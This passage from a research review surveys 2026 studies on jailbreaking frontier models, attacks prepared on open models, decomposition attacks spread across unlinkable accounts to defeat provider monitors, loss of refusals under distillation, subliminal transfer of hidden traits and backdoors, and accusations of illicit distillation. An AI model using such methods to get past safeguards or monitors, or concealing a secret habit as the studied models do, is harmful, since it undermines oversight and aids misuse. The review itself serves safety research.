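where $p$ is the attack's success rate, $\delta$ is how far the attacker model's capability exceeds the target's, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for that target. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The equation describes an S-shaped curve. The attack works well while the attacker model is at least as capable as the target, and its success drops sharply once the target is ahead. Some early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, which suggests that heavy safety training can make up for a capability gap.

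If the pattern holds, a protected model becomes easier to attack each time someone releases a better open model, even though the protected model itself has not changed. The elicitation experiment exposed another form of this risk, which also involves several models. The pattern also implies that human attackers, whose abilities are roughly fixed, will find newer models harder to break.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) gives more recent figures from automated attacks on three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests. The best attack succeeded on 8.5% of the requests against Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. An answer counted as a success only if at least four of five judging models, each from a different company, rated it harmful. Most successes came within the first one or two revisions.

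The newest model did worst, but Franco used a different attacker model against it, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Much of Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 comes from declining to reply more often. It answered 56.1% of the requests in the main comparison, while Opus 4.8 answered 91.0%. On the requests each model answered, the best attack succeeded at almost the same rate, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. The tests did not include the extra filters and monitoring that a finished product may have, so attacks on a real service should succeed less often.

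Costs vary even more than success rates. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as ones that work on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five dangerous fields. They estimated that finding one by randomly combining known techniques would cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither 1,000 random combinations nor 500 chosen by experts produced one against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. However, they excluded methods that adapt to the target's replies, as attacker models do, so Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may be cheaper to break than the test suggests.

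A jailbreak is more useful against a strong model than against a weak one. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much accuracy models lost on science questions under 28 jailbreaks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% on average, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Anthropic's current classifiers stopped most of the 28, but one automated attack got past them 92% to 100% of the time with almost no loss of accuracy. The team measured this on only 25 harmful prompts. Someone with such a jailbreak would have little reason to split a task and consult a second model. Russinovich and colleagues therefore expect decomposition to appeal more as direct jailbreaks come to require more resources.

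### Attacks prepared on an open model

An attacker can develop a jailbreak on an open model and send only the finished version to the protected model, so its provider sees none of the failed drafts. The transferred attack works only if both models share the weakness.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, used 10,329 jailbreak prompts and 20 open models to study when a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another. Transfer was more likely when the jailbreak was strong against the original model and when the two models had similar internal representations of harmless prompts. They then trained three open models on harmless answers from a model of a different family. Jailbreaks developed on the retrained models worked better against the model that had supplied the answers. Harmless outputs can therefore give an attacker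 a model that is better for developing jailbreaks, as well as more capable. The targets in these tests were open models too, so the study does not show how much the method helps against a commercial service with its own classifiers. Angell and colleagues recommend such external classifiers as the defence because retraining a copy does not reproduce them.

Recent studies report very different success rates for transferred attacks on protected models. In the table, *TAO-Attack* (2026), *JailBound* (2026) and *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) all report new ways of generating jailbreaks.

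| Source | Open model used to prepare the attack | Success against protected models |
|---|---|---|
| *TAO-Attack* | Vicuna 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo 82%; low on GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 and 2 Flash |
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.2%; GPT-4.1 29.5%; Claude Sonnet 4.5 20.8% |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 70%; Gemini 3 Flash 70%; Claude Opus 4.7 17.5%; Claude Sonnet 4.6 15% |

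Attacks hidden in images did even worse. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave harmful answers 24% of the time without an attack and 26% with one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 30% to 20%. The open model used to prepare the images was far smaller than either target, which probably explains part of the failure.

Russinovich and colleagues conclude that reusable prompt templates and transferred strings of text increasingly fail, and that successful attackers now tend to search against the particular target or send many more requests. The other evidence broadly supports this. In Franco's tests, fixed templates succeeded 0.17% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5, and Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to do poorly because providers patch them. But 28 of the 40 attacks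 that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues had prepared on gpt-oss-120b worked unchanged on GPT-5, so the decline depends a good deal on the provider and the attack.

None of these studies followed one set of attacks over several years, so it is hard to say how fast transfer is declining. Wider comparisons have the same problem. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers by 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 points in the previous edition. It warns against treating this as an improvement in safety because the models, attacks and graders had all changed.

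### What a provider can see in its own traffic

A provider has some chance of noticing an attacker model, because revising a jailbreak against the target tends to leave a series of refused requests on one account. The series may be short, since most of Franco's successes came early. A transferred attack shows the provider only the final attempt. A well-executed decomposition attack stands out only if the provider looks at the requests together.

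Earlier studies found that a monitor can stop the attack if it sees all the requests for one harmful task, because it can track what the answers provide together and withhold the last piece. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked what happens if the attacker spreads the requests over accounts that the provider cannot connect.

Their main argument compares two situations. In one, three unrelated customers each ask for a different piece of a harmful task. In the other, one attacker holds all three accounts and combines the answers out of the provider's sight. In both cases, the provider receives the same requests from the same accounts in the same order. Any monitor that relies only on this traffic must therefore act the same way in both, however much computing power it has, because the traffic doesn't show whether one person controls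 the accounts.

A monitor can still use indirect clues. For example, it can be stricter with new accounts if the attacker's accounts are new and the ordinary customers who ask for such pieces have long-standing ones. This fails if many of those customers are also new, because the monitor then has to treat both groups alike. If it blocks 1% of each group's requests for these pieces, a task with four pieces, about the average in the experiments, would get through on the first attempt $0.99^4 \approx 96\%$ of the time.

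The provider could block far more, such as half of all requests for these particular pieces. If few customers ask for them, this might barely change the overall refusal rate, although it would be a serious nuisance for the people who need them. An attacker would then get all four pieces of a task on the first attempt only about 6% of the time. But if each retry had a fresh 50% chance of success, one who tried every piece up to five times would collect all four about 88% of the time. Sun and colleagues prove more generally that, at any fixed low rate of blocking ordinary customers, the attack's chance of success approaches certainty as retries increase.

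The experiments used 91 tasks and 11,393 ordinary requests for the same pieces. A monitor could block at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten monitors either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many ordinary customers. On kinds of task that were new to the monitors, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded by the second. In a separate test, an attacker that learned only from which requests the monitor allowed or blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that never changed its approach.

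These results assume an attacker who can keep opening accounts that the provider cannot link. A careless attacker, or one with a single verified account, is much easier to catch. In the biology test, the orchestrating model made 10 to 25 successful consultations per answer. A monitor could examine these together if they all came from one customer, but the attacker could also split them between companies so that no provider had the full record. Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs something its request logs cannot supply, such as reliable proof of identity, a cost for opening new accounts, or control over how customers use the answers.

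## What a student model inherits from its teacher

Once a customer has collected a protected model's answers, the provider cannot control what kind of model the customer trains on them. Anthropic warns that "illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards", and the US government has made the same accusation.

The teacher's classifiers stay with its developer, but the behaviour stored in the student's weights can go wrong in three ways. The collected answers may contain no refusals, so the student never learns to refuse. The student may already refuse some requests, and training on the new answers may weaken that habit. Or the teacher may have a hidden flaw that passes to the student along with its skill.

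### When the answers contain no refusals

Someone who distills a protected model mostly asks it questions that it will answer, so the dataset contains few refusals. Training on it mainly makes helpful answers more likely, and a base model trained this way won't learn to decline requests. The student's developer can add safety training afterwards, but someone running an elicitation attack has no reason to.

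A student can also fail to inherit its teacher's restraint when every answer in the dataset is meant to be careful. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B to judge whether a question about demographic groups depends on a real difference between them. One such question is whether a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic as its director of religious education. For each question, a teacher model received the correct verdict and wrote a short explanation, with instructions not to repeat harmful material.

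Training on these explanations raised the student's accuracy from 39.0% to 68.2%, but its own explanations became more harmful. In the team's illustration, the student correctly decides that the diocese may prefer a Catholic, then adds that Catholics have superior moral understanding. A test that scored only the verdicts would have missed this harm. The teacher could explain the same verdicts without harmful content, so the student had learned the teacher's reasoning but not how to leave such content out. However, some of the harm may have come from the training data, because the teacher occasionally dwelt on harmful material despite its instructions.

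The team then had the teacher write safer explanations for the affected questions and trained the student on those as well, which cut the number of harmful cases by 72.6%. The team had found those cases in its test set, so the fix may work less well on new questions.

An obvious remedy for missing refusals is to collect some. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and fine-tuned three open models on its replies. They then tested the students on MultiJail, a separate set of 3,150 harmful prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the MultiJail prompts, and the table shows the share for each student.

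| Student | Before distillation | After training on all replies | After training on plain refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Training on all of o1-mini's replies made Gemma and Qwen clearly less safe. Llama became slightly less safe, but the change was within the range of chance across repeated training runs. The team attributes the loss of safety mainly to replies that were safe but came close to harmful subjects, such as careful discussions of controversial history. Another model classified a third of o1-mini's replies as this type and 57% as plain refusals. Training on only the plain refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they were before training, but Gemma still became less safe.

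MultiJail contains only harmful prompts, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The improvement may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to refuse. Part of the earlier rise in unsafe answers also reflects better language ability rather than weaker safety, since a model has to be able to answer in a language to give a harmful answer in it. In Swahili and Javanese, Qwen gave fewer unintelligible replies after distillation, and its unsafe answers increased by a similar amount.

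### When training wears refusals away

All three students also got worse at school mathematics. Llama's accuracy fell from 70.4% to 62.6%, although the training had nothing to do with arithmetic. This suggests that some of the damage came from further training itself, regardless of its content. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on harmless, human-written examples also weakened a model's refusals.

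Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested distillation on harmless data directly. They paired a small open model with a larger one from the same family and trained it on a standard set of ordinary instructions, using the loss

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{teacher}}$$

Here $L_{\text{ref}}$ measures how poorly the student fits the dataset's reference answers, and $L_{\text{teacher}}$ measures how much the student's probabilities for each next token, or piece of a word, differ from the teacher's. The team set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which weights the two equally. For comparison, it also trained students on the reference answers alone.

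Each version of the training used either chat format, which includes the special markers for the start of the user's turn and the model's turn, or plain format, which leaves them out. The tests always used chat format, as a finished product would. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded in each of two collections, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

| Student and test | Before | No teacher, chat format | Teacher, plain format | Teacher, chat format |
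|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

Distillation made the students answer more harmful requests in nearly every case, and chat format weakened their safety more than plain format did in every case. Chat format also produced more useful assistants, so developers have a reason to choose it.

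Much of this loss comes from continuing to train a model on ordinary conversation, whoever wrote it, since students trained without a teacher also became less safe. On SORRY-Bench, Gemma and Qwen lost about as much from the reference answers alone as they did with a teacher, while Llama's rate rose by 2 points without a teacher and by 4 with one. On HarmBench, the loss was greater with a teacher for Llama and Gemma but not for Qwen.

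Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format matters more than the teacher's, but in their results the combination appears to matter most. The rates for Llama and Gemma rose by 1 to 2 points when only the student used chat format, and by 4 to 35 points when the teacher used it too.

The method of distillation may matter too. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests on 121 models, including models that different teams had distilled into the same starting model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.9 out of 100 for adversarial robustness, and a version distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.6. With IDA, the method behind the Cogito family of models, the score fell only moderately on Llama and rose on Qwen2.5 14B.

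That collapse is weak evidence about safeguards, because the test measures whether a model still classifies sentences correctly after someone has changed a few words. Some of its tasks have only two or three possible answers, so a score of 2.6 is far below what guessing would normally achieve. Reasoning models write at length, and some answers may have hit the 2,048-token limit before reaching a verdict or taken a form that the scorer rejected. The scores that do measure safeguards fell less. On the same Llama model, R1 distillation lowered the score for handling harmful content from 96.6 to 73.4 and the score for resisting jailbreaks from 55.4 to 43.9.

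In off-policy distillation, the student trains only on text the teacher wrote. Deniz and colleagues think this makes the student brittle, because with one fixed answer to each question, it can reduce its loss by becoming almost certain of that exact wording. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own text and the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to each next token, so the student also gets corrections where it goes wrong.

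To check this, the team compared each model's internal representations of 50 prompts with those of the original Llama. The average similarity was 0.09 after R1 distillation and 0.83 after IDA, where 1 means the representations point in the same direction. This confirms that R1 distillation changed the model more, but the two methods had different aims and training data. Another R1-distilled model, built on Qwen3 8B, scored 65.6 for adversarial robustness, so off-policy training does not always cause a collapse.

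Distilling a model against its developer's will is usually off-policy because a protected service normally returns only text. Zhang and colleagues, for example, could not obtain o1-mini's token probabilities.

### Subliminal learning

A developer can send the student harmful requests to measure how much of the teacher's refusal behavior it has lost. Other traits may pass to a student through data that shows readers no sign of them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

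*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the basic experiment. The researchers give the teacher a hidden instruction that it loves cats, then ask it only to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune the student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

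Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise Cloud and colleagues' explanation, which depends on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. A simplified version shows why. Suppose both start at $\theta_0$, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change $\Delta$. For any input $x$, its output shifts by about $J(x)\Delta$, where the matrix $J(x)$ records how the output responds to each weight. If the student learns to imitate the teacher on $x$ by reducing the squared difference between their outputs, its first training step is

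$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J(x)^{\top} J(x)\,\Delta$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is then

$$\Delta \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J(x)\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap cannot be negative, whatever $x$ is about. Learning to imitate the teacher on lists of numbers moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least no further away in that direction, and the love of cats is part of that change. The result holds only for a small step and does not determine how strongly the trait will appear. A student with different weights has a different $J$, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

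*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that the transfer of a trait from teacher to student depends mostly on the few places where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Tang and colleagues took number lists written by a teacher with a favourite animal and replaced them with random lists that kept only how often the teacher had used each number. These lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in small Pythia models, a family of open research models, and 5% to 36% in the larger OLMo models. So part of the signal is that the teacher uses some numbers slightly more often than others, which a filter that looks for animal words would miss.

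The effect extends beyond favourite animals. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students may pick up traits related to the teacher's trait as well as the trait itself. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger) and the skill of counting letters can also transfer. In the letter-counting experiment, a teacher that had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy answered unrelated questions. A student based on the same model got better at counting letters after training on those answers, though it remained far behind the teacher.

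Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. They fine-tuned with LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The preference transferred best with medium-sized matrices and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The transfer also depended on the prompt. In one case, a student named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with the standing instruction used in training, and 12.9% of the time when tested without one. The untrained model named wolves 8.9% of the time.

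Tang and colleagues produced subliminal learning by training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so it is not just an artefact of LoRA. But it clearly depends on details that a developer may change without knowing they matter.

### Transfer between different models

A rival developer cannot start from the weights of a protected model, so the rival's student will almost always have a different base. Several teams have looked for subliminal transfer between models with different bases and found none. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports tests in both directions between OLMo and Qwen with three animals. When an OLMo model with a preference for cats taught Qwen, for example, the student named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. In *Beyond Owls*, a letter-counting skill did not pass to a Nemotron student, which had an accuracy of 9.5%,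 compared with 9.3% for a student whose teacher had no special skill.

Tang and colleagues found transfer between different models, but it was much weaker. A training run passed their test if the student named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any comparison student did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of runs passed, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among those that passed. Between Pythia and OLMo, 14% passed, with a median gain of 2.5 points. Shared weights therefore help a great deal but are not necessary. Most of these experiments used a model with 160 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and some of the strongest transfer came after training long enough to damage the student's language ability.

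The best evidence on more complicated traits comes from Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI models safely when they may be untrustworthy. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, October 2026) tested whether distillation could expose what a model hides. The teachers were 14 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had given a secret habit, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and had trained not to admit it. The students trained on each teacher's answers to ordinary chat questions.

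When the team asked directly, the teachers revealed the habit 22% of the time on average and the students 65%. The students apparently learned the habit more readily than the concealment. The team used each student's highest rate during training, which inflates the students' figure, but students of a teacher with no secret habit rarely described one. Removing every training example in which the habit showed made no significant difference, so most of the transfer was subliminal.

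A student with a different base gained much less. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on identical data, revealed the habits only 18% of the time, less than the teachers themselves. Llama 3.1 70B, which shares the teachers' pre-training but had different later training, reached 63%. The shared pre-trained model seems to be what matters, though the 8B model's much smaller size may explain part of the gap.

The elicitation attack can still work when the teacher and student have different base models. Claude's harmless chemistry answers improved Llama because they openly demonstrated useful techniques, and a student from any model family can learn from an answer's content.

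### Separating skill from hidden traits

Prasanna and colleagues also tried to transfer a skill without the trait that came with it. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on the outputs of a Qwen model that had a hidden instruction to love a particular animal. The outputs were 60% chat answers and 40% solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and the team removed every answer that mentioned the animal or related words. Llama became better at mathematics but also named the animal 34% of the time, so a simple preference did pass between model families here. The team suspects that this may partly reflect how readily the word comes up, rather than a real preference.

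When the team used 1,000 examples 16 times each instead of 16,000 examples once, the animal preference fell from 34% to 2% and the gain in mathematics remained. This may be because the student memorises particular wordings and so learns less of the faint pattern across many answers, but the team does not know whether this would hold for more complex traits.

Rewriting the teacher's answers was a worse trade-off. The most effective rewriting cut the preference to 5%, but it destroyed much of the useful reasoning, which reduced accuracy in mathematics from 77% to 53%. Rewriting only the questions did not reduce accuracy but left the preference at 22%.

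Another method, called inoculation prompting, tells the student during training that it loves the animal, so that training does less to instill the preference. Researchers then remove the instruction for testing. This worked well when the instruction named the specific animal and poorly when it mentioned animals in general. A developer therefore has to know which trait to guard against, which is a serious limit if the teacher's flaw is secret.

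These experiments used a preference for a favourite animal as a stand-in for a dangerous disposition. The mathematics answers alone transferred too little of this preference to study, so the team added the chat answers to transmit it. A rival's model trained only on technical answers might therefore inherit fewer hidden traits than one trained on the teacher's general conversation.

### Passing safety on deliberately

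If a student can acquire habits that nobody intended, a developer may also be able to give it good ones. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher called SafeLM, whose creators had built safety into its pre-training by rewriting moderately unsafe web pages as safer text and turning the worst ones into refusals and educational articles. SafeLM's refusals mostly survive later fine-tuning, but it is otherwise a weak model.

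The students learned on-policy. A student wrote a response, and training reduced the loss

$$\ell_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{l}\sum_{v} p_l(v)\,\log\frac{p_l(v)}{q_l(v)}\right]$$

where $p_l(v)$ and $q_l(v)$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token $v$ at position $l$ of the student's own response. The loss is zero when the two agree everywhere. The team added training on ordinary instructions to preserve the student's general ability, and then fine-tuned each finished model on harmless school mathematics to see whether its safety lasted. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that succeeded across four tests. All the students started as the same 1.7-billion-weight model.

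| Model | Before mathematics training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Student with ordinary safety training only | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Student trained off-policy on SafeLM's text | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Student trained on-policy by SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Student trained on-policy by a teacher with ordinary safety training | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| SafeLM itself | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The on-policy student of SafeLM kept most of its safety and was far more capable than its teacher, averaging 48.2% on general tests against SafeLM's 27.4%. The off-policy student looked just as safe until the mathematics training, so a developer who tested it only on release day would have seen no problem.

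The benefit required both a suitable teacher and the right method. Larger models from another family also benefited, though less. After mathematics training, Llama 3 8B answered 11.9% of the harmful requests, compared with 16.7% for a version with ordinary safety training.

Inherited safety gives little protection against someone who wants to remove it. When the team replaced 10% of the mathematics examples with harmful ones, the on-policy student was only slightly safer than the one with ordinary safety training, scoring 51.0% against 57.4% on a harder set of questions, where lower is safer. At 20% or more, the difference disappeared, while SafeLM remained much safer than either.

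### Where the claim holds

The experiments support the developers' claim only conditionally. A student trained on ordinary answers will probably refuse less reliably than before if its developer does nothing afterwards. But most of the students still refused most harmful requests, and Zhang and colleagues showed that a modest amount of further training on plain refusals can restore or even improve on the original behaviour. The safety of a rival's finished model therefore depends largely on whether the rival does this further training.

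The technical claim depends little on whether the distillation is illicit, because a company that distills its own model with the same data and method risks the same loss. But the company has the teacher's weights and probabilities, which make on-policy distillation much easier, and a commercial motive to test the result before selling it. A rival working from collected text has neither the weights nor the developer's knowledge of the teacher's flaws. None of these experiments compared a model that a rival had distilled from a current protected model with one built from scratch, so the claim that such distilled models are less safe in practice is an inference.

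Hidden traits are a greater concern for people who use datasets of unknown origin. Someone who downloads outputs from a stranger may be training a popular open model on answers from a modified copy of that same model, which is when subliminal learning is strongest. Reading the dataset would not reveal the problem. Tang and colleagues recommend examining what the teacher trained on, but the downloader often cannot tell which model the teacher was.

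## When distillation counts as an attack

Distillation can produce a model with weaker safeguards whether a company is shrinking its own model or copying a rival's, so the loss of safeguards cannot be what makes distillation an attack. American developers who complain of attacks cite other conditions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines illicit distillation as an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" to replicate a model's capabilities without authorisation, so it requires scale, secrecy, a purpose and a lack of consent together. OpenAI focuses on purpose. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*, it accepts that distillation has legitimate uses but does not allow customers to build "imitation frontier AI models" from its outputs. Google thinks an attack needs no deception, and Futurism quotes its warning that people can try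 to clone a model through legitimate access.

Under the simplest workable definition, distillation is adversarial when it is done against the will of the teacher model's developer, whether or not anyone lied to get access.

### Hard cases

Thinking Machines, a US laboratory, pre-trained its Inkling model independently but started its fine-tuning with data from Kimi K2.5, an open model made by Moonshot. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* notes that this was legal, while the equivalent use of GPT or Claude outputs is prohibited. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that Nvidia's Nemotron models also benefited a good deal from Chinese open models. Both American companies had permission to use another developer's model to improve their own, whereas American developers accuse Moonshot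 of doing the same without permission.

Permission becomes harder to trace when a student model is used to train another. The US government alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K2, an earlier model in the same family, on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-4o. If so, Inkling may have gained some of GPT-4o's skill through Moonshot, which had agreed to the copying of its model, without OpenAI's agreement. Lambert describes a longer chain, in which a GPT model produces data for a small model that converts PDF files to text, and someone then trains a third model from scratch on that text. He asks whether the third model is distilled from GPT and leaves the question open. It seems best to count only the model trained directly on the outputs as distilled, because otherwise almost any model trained on recent text would qualify.

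Suppose a rival registers under its own name, pays its bills, keeps within every limit and trains a competing model on the answers. This case is harder for anyone who thinks deception is the main wrong, because the rival has fooled nobody. It is still adversarial by the test of consent, since the terms of service generally forbid it. Such distillation is also apparently common. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk said that AI companies generally distill one another, and answered "Partly" when pressed for a yes.

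Lambert wants to use the word "attack" only for how someone gains access to a model. He would call the Chinese campaigns jailbreaking or abuse, because the label "distillation attack" could discredit a technique that universities and small companies depend on. He is right that identity fraud is wrong whatever the customer later does with the answers. But his approach would treat a rival that pays openly as a legitimate customer, and OpenAI and Google do not. He also reports that developers have mostly not enforced their bans on competing models, which makes it hard for customers to know what developers actually object to.

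Scale is more useful for detecting distillation attacks than for defining them. The smallest campaign Anthropic described in February involved about 150,000 exchanges, while Kaunismaa and colleagues needed only about 5,000 harmless answers to improve an open model at chemical weapons tasks. Large datasets can also be legitimate, such as the roughly 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning data that Lambert's team used for Olmo 3.

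Collecting model-written text from the public web falls outside the definition, or at least at its edge. A developer that gathers billions of pages will collect many AI answers, but it has not chosen a teacher model, queried it or accepted its terms. Buying a collection of outputs is different. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. SenseTime would not have needed an account to do this, but it would presumably have known what it was buying and that Anthropic objected. Someone who downloads a stranger's unlabelled dataset may not know what it contains or that the model's developer objects.

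The test of consent is awkward for Anthropic and OpenAI, which rely on it but trained their own models on other people's work without asking. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim over pirated books, and OpenAI faces a group of copyright cases, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The companies may have a good legal defense, but they need to explain why consent matters more for a model's answers than for the writing it learned from.

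### The accusations

In early 2025, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap model had just startled Silicon Valley, might have broken OpenAI's terms by distilling its models. OpenAI repeated the charge on 12 February 2026 in a letter to the House committee on competition with China. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and described Chinese companies reaching OpenAI's models through unauthorised resellers.

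Google published its own complaint the same day. It had caught someone sending Gemini more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to copy its reasoning in languages other than English. Google called this intellectual property theft and blamed private companies and researchers, without naming any.

On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' traffic. DeepSeek also asked Claude for harmless-sounding alternatives to politically sensitive questions, which Anthropic thinks was meant to teach DeepSeek's models to avoid censored subjects. None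 of the three companies had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

The US government made the same accusation in April, in a White House memorandum and a State Department cable that named the same three companies. China's foreign ministry called the claims "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). By July Anthropic had also accused Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, of running 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fraudulent accounts in six weeks. Those figures come from *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026), which mainly covers a new accusation against Moonshot.

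Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, made that accusation on 22 July. He wrote that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable to develop Kimi K3, released the week before, and had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching US models to avoid detection. Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. China's commerce ministry also rejected the charge and argued that distillation is widespread in both China and the US, according to CSET's translation of its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

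On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued joint advisory AA26-251A. They alleged that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The table gives the main allegations against each company, as described in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

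| Company | American models it allegedly used | What it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | Training data for R1 and V3, including reasoning and legal skills |
| Moonshot | Fable 5, GPT-4o and many others | Training data for Kimi K2 and K3, including coding and mathematics |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Better customer service and agent skills in Qwen |
| MiniMax | Claude, Claude Code and Gemini | Reasoning and reinforcement learning data for its M2 model |
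| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 | Coding and agent skills for its Step 4 model |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness" but, as SecureWorld points out, presented no direct evidence that the state had directed the companies. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. China's commerce ministry said the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis, and accused Washington of politicising an ordinary technical and commercial matter, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

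Two days after the advisory, Anthropic published new figures. The table compares them with its February ones.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
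| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | None | No figure |

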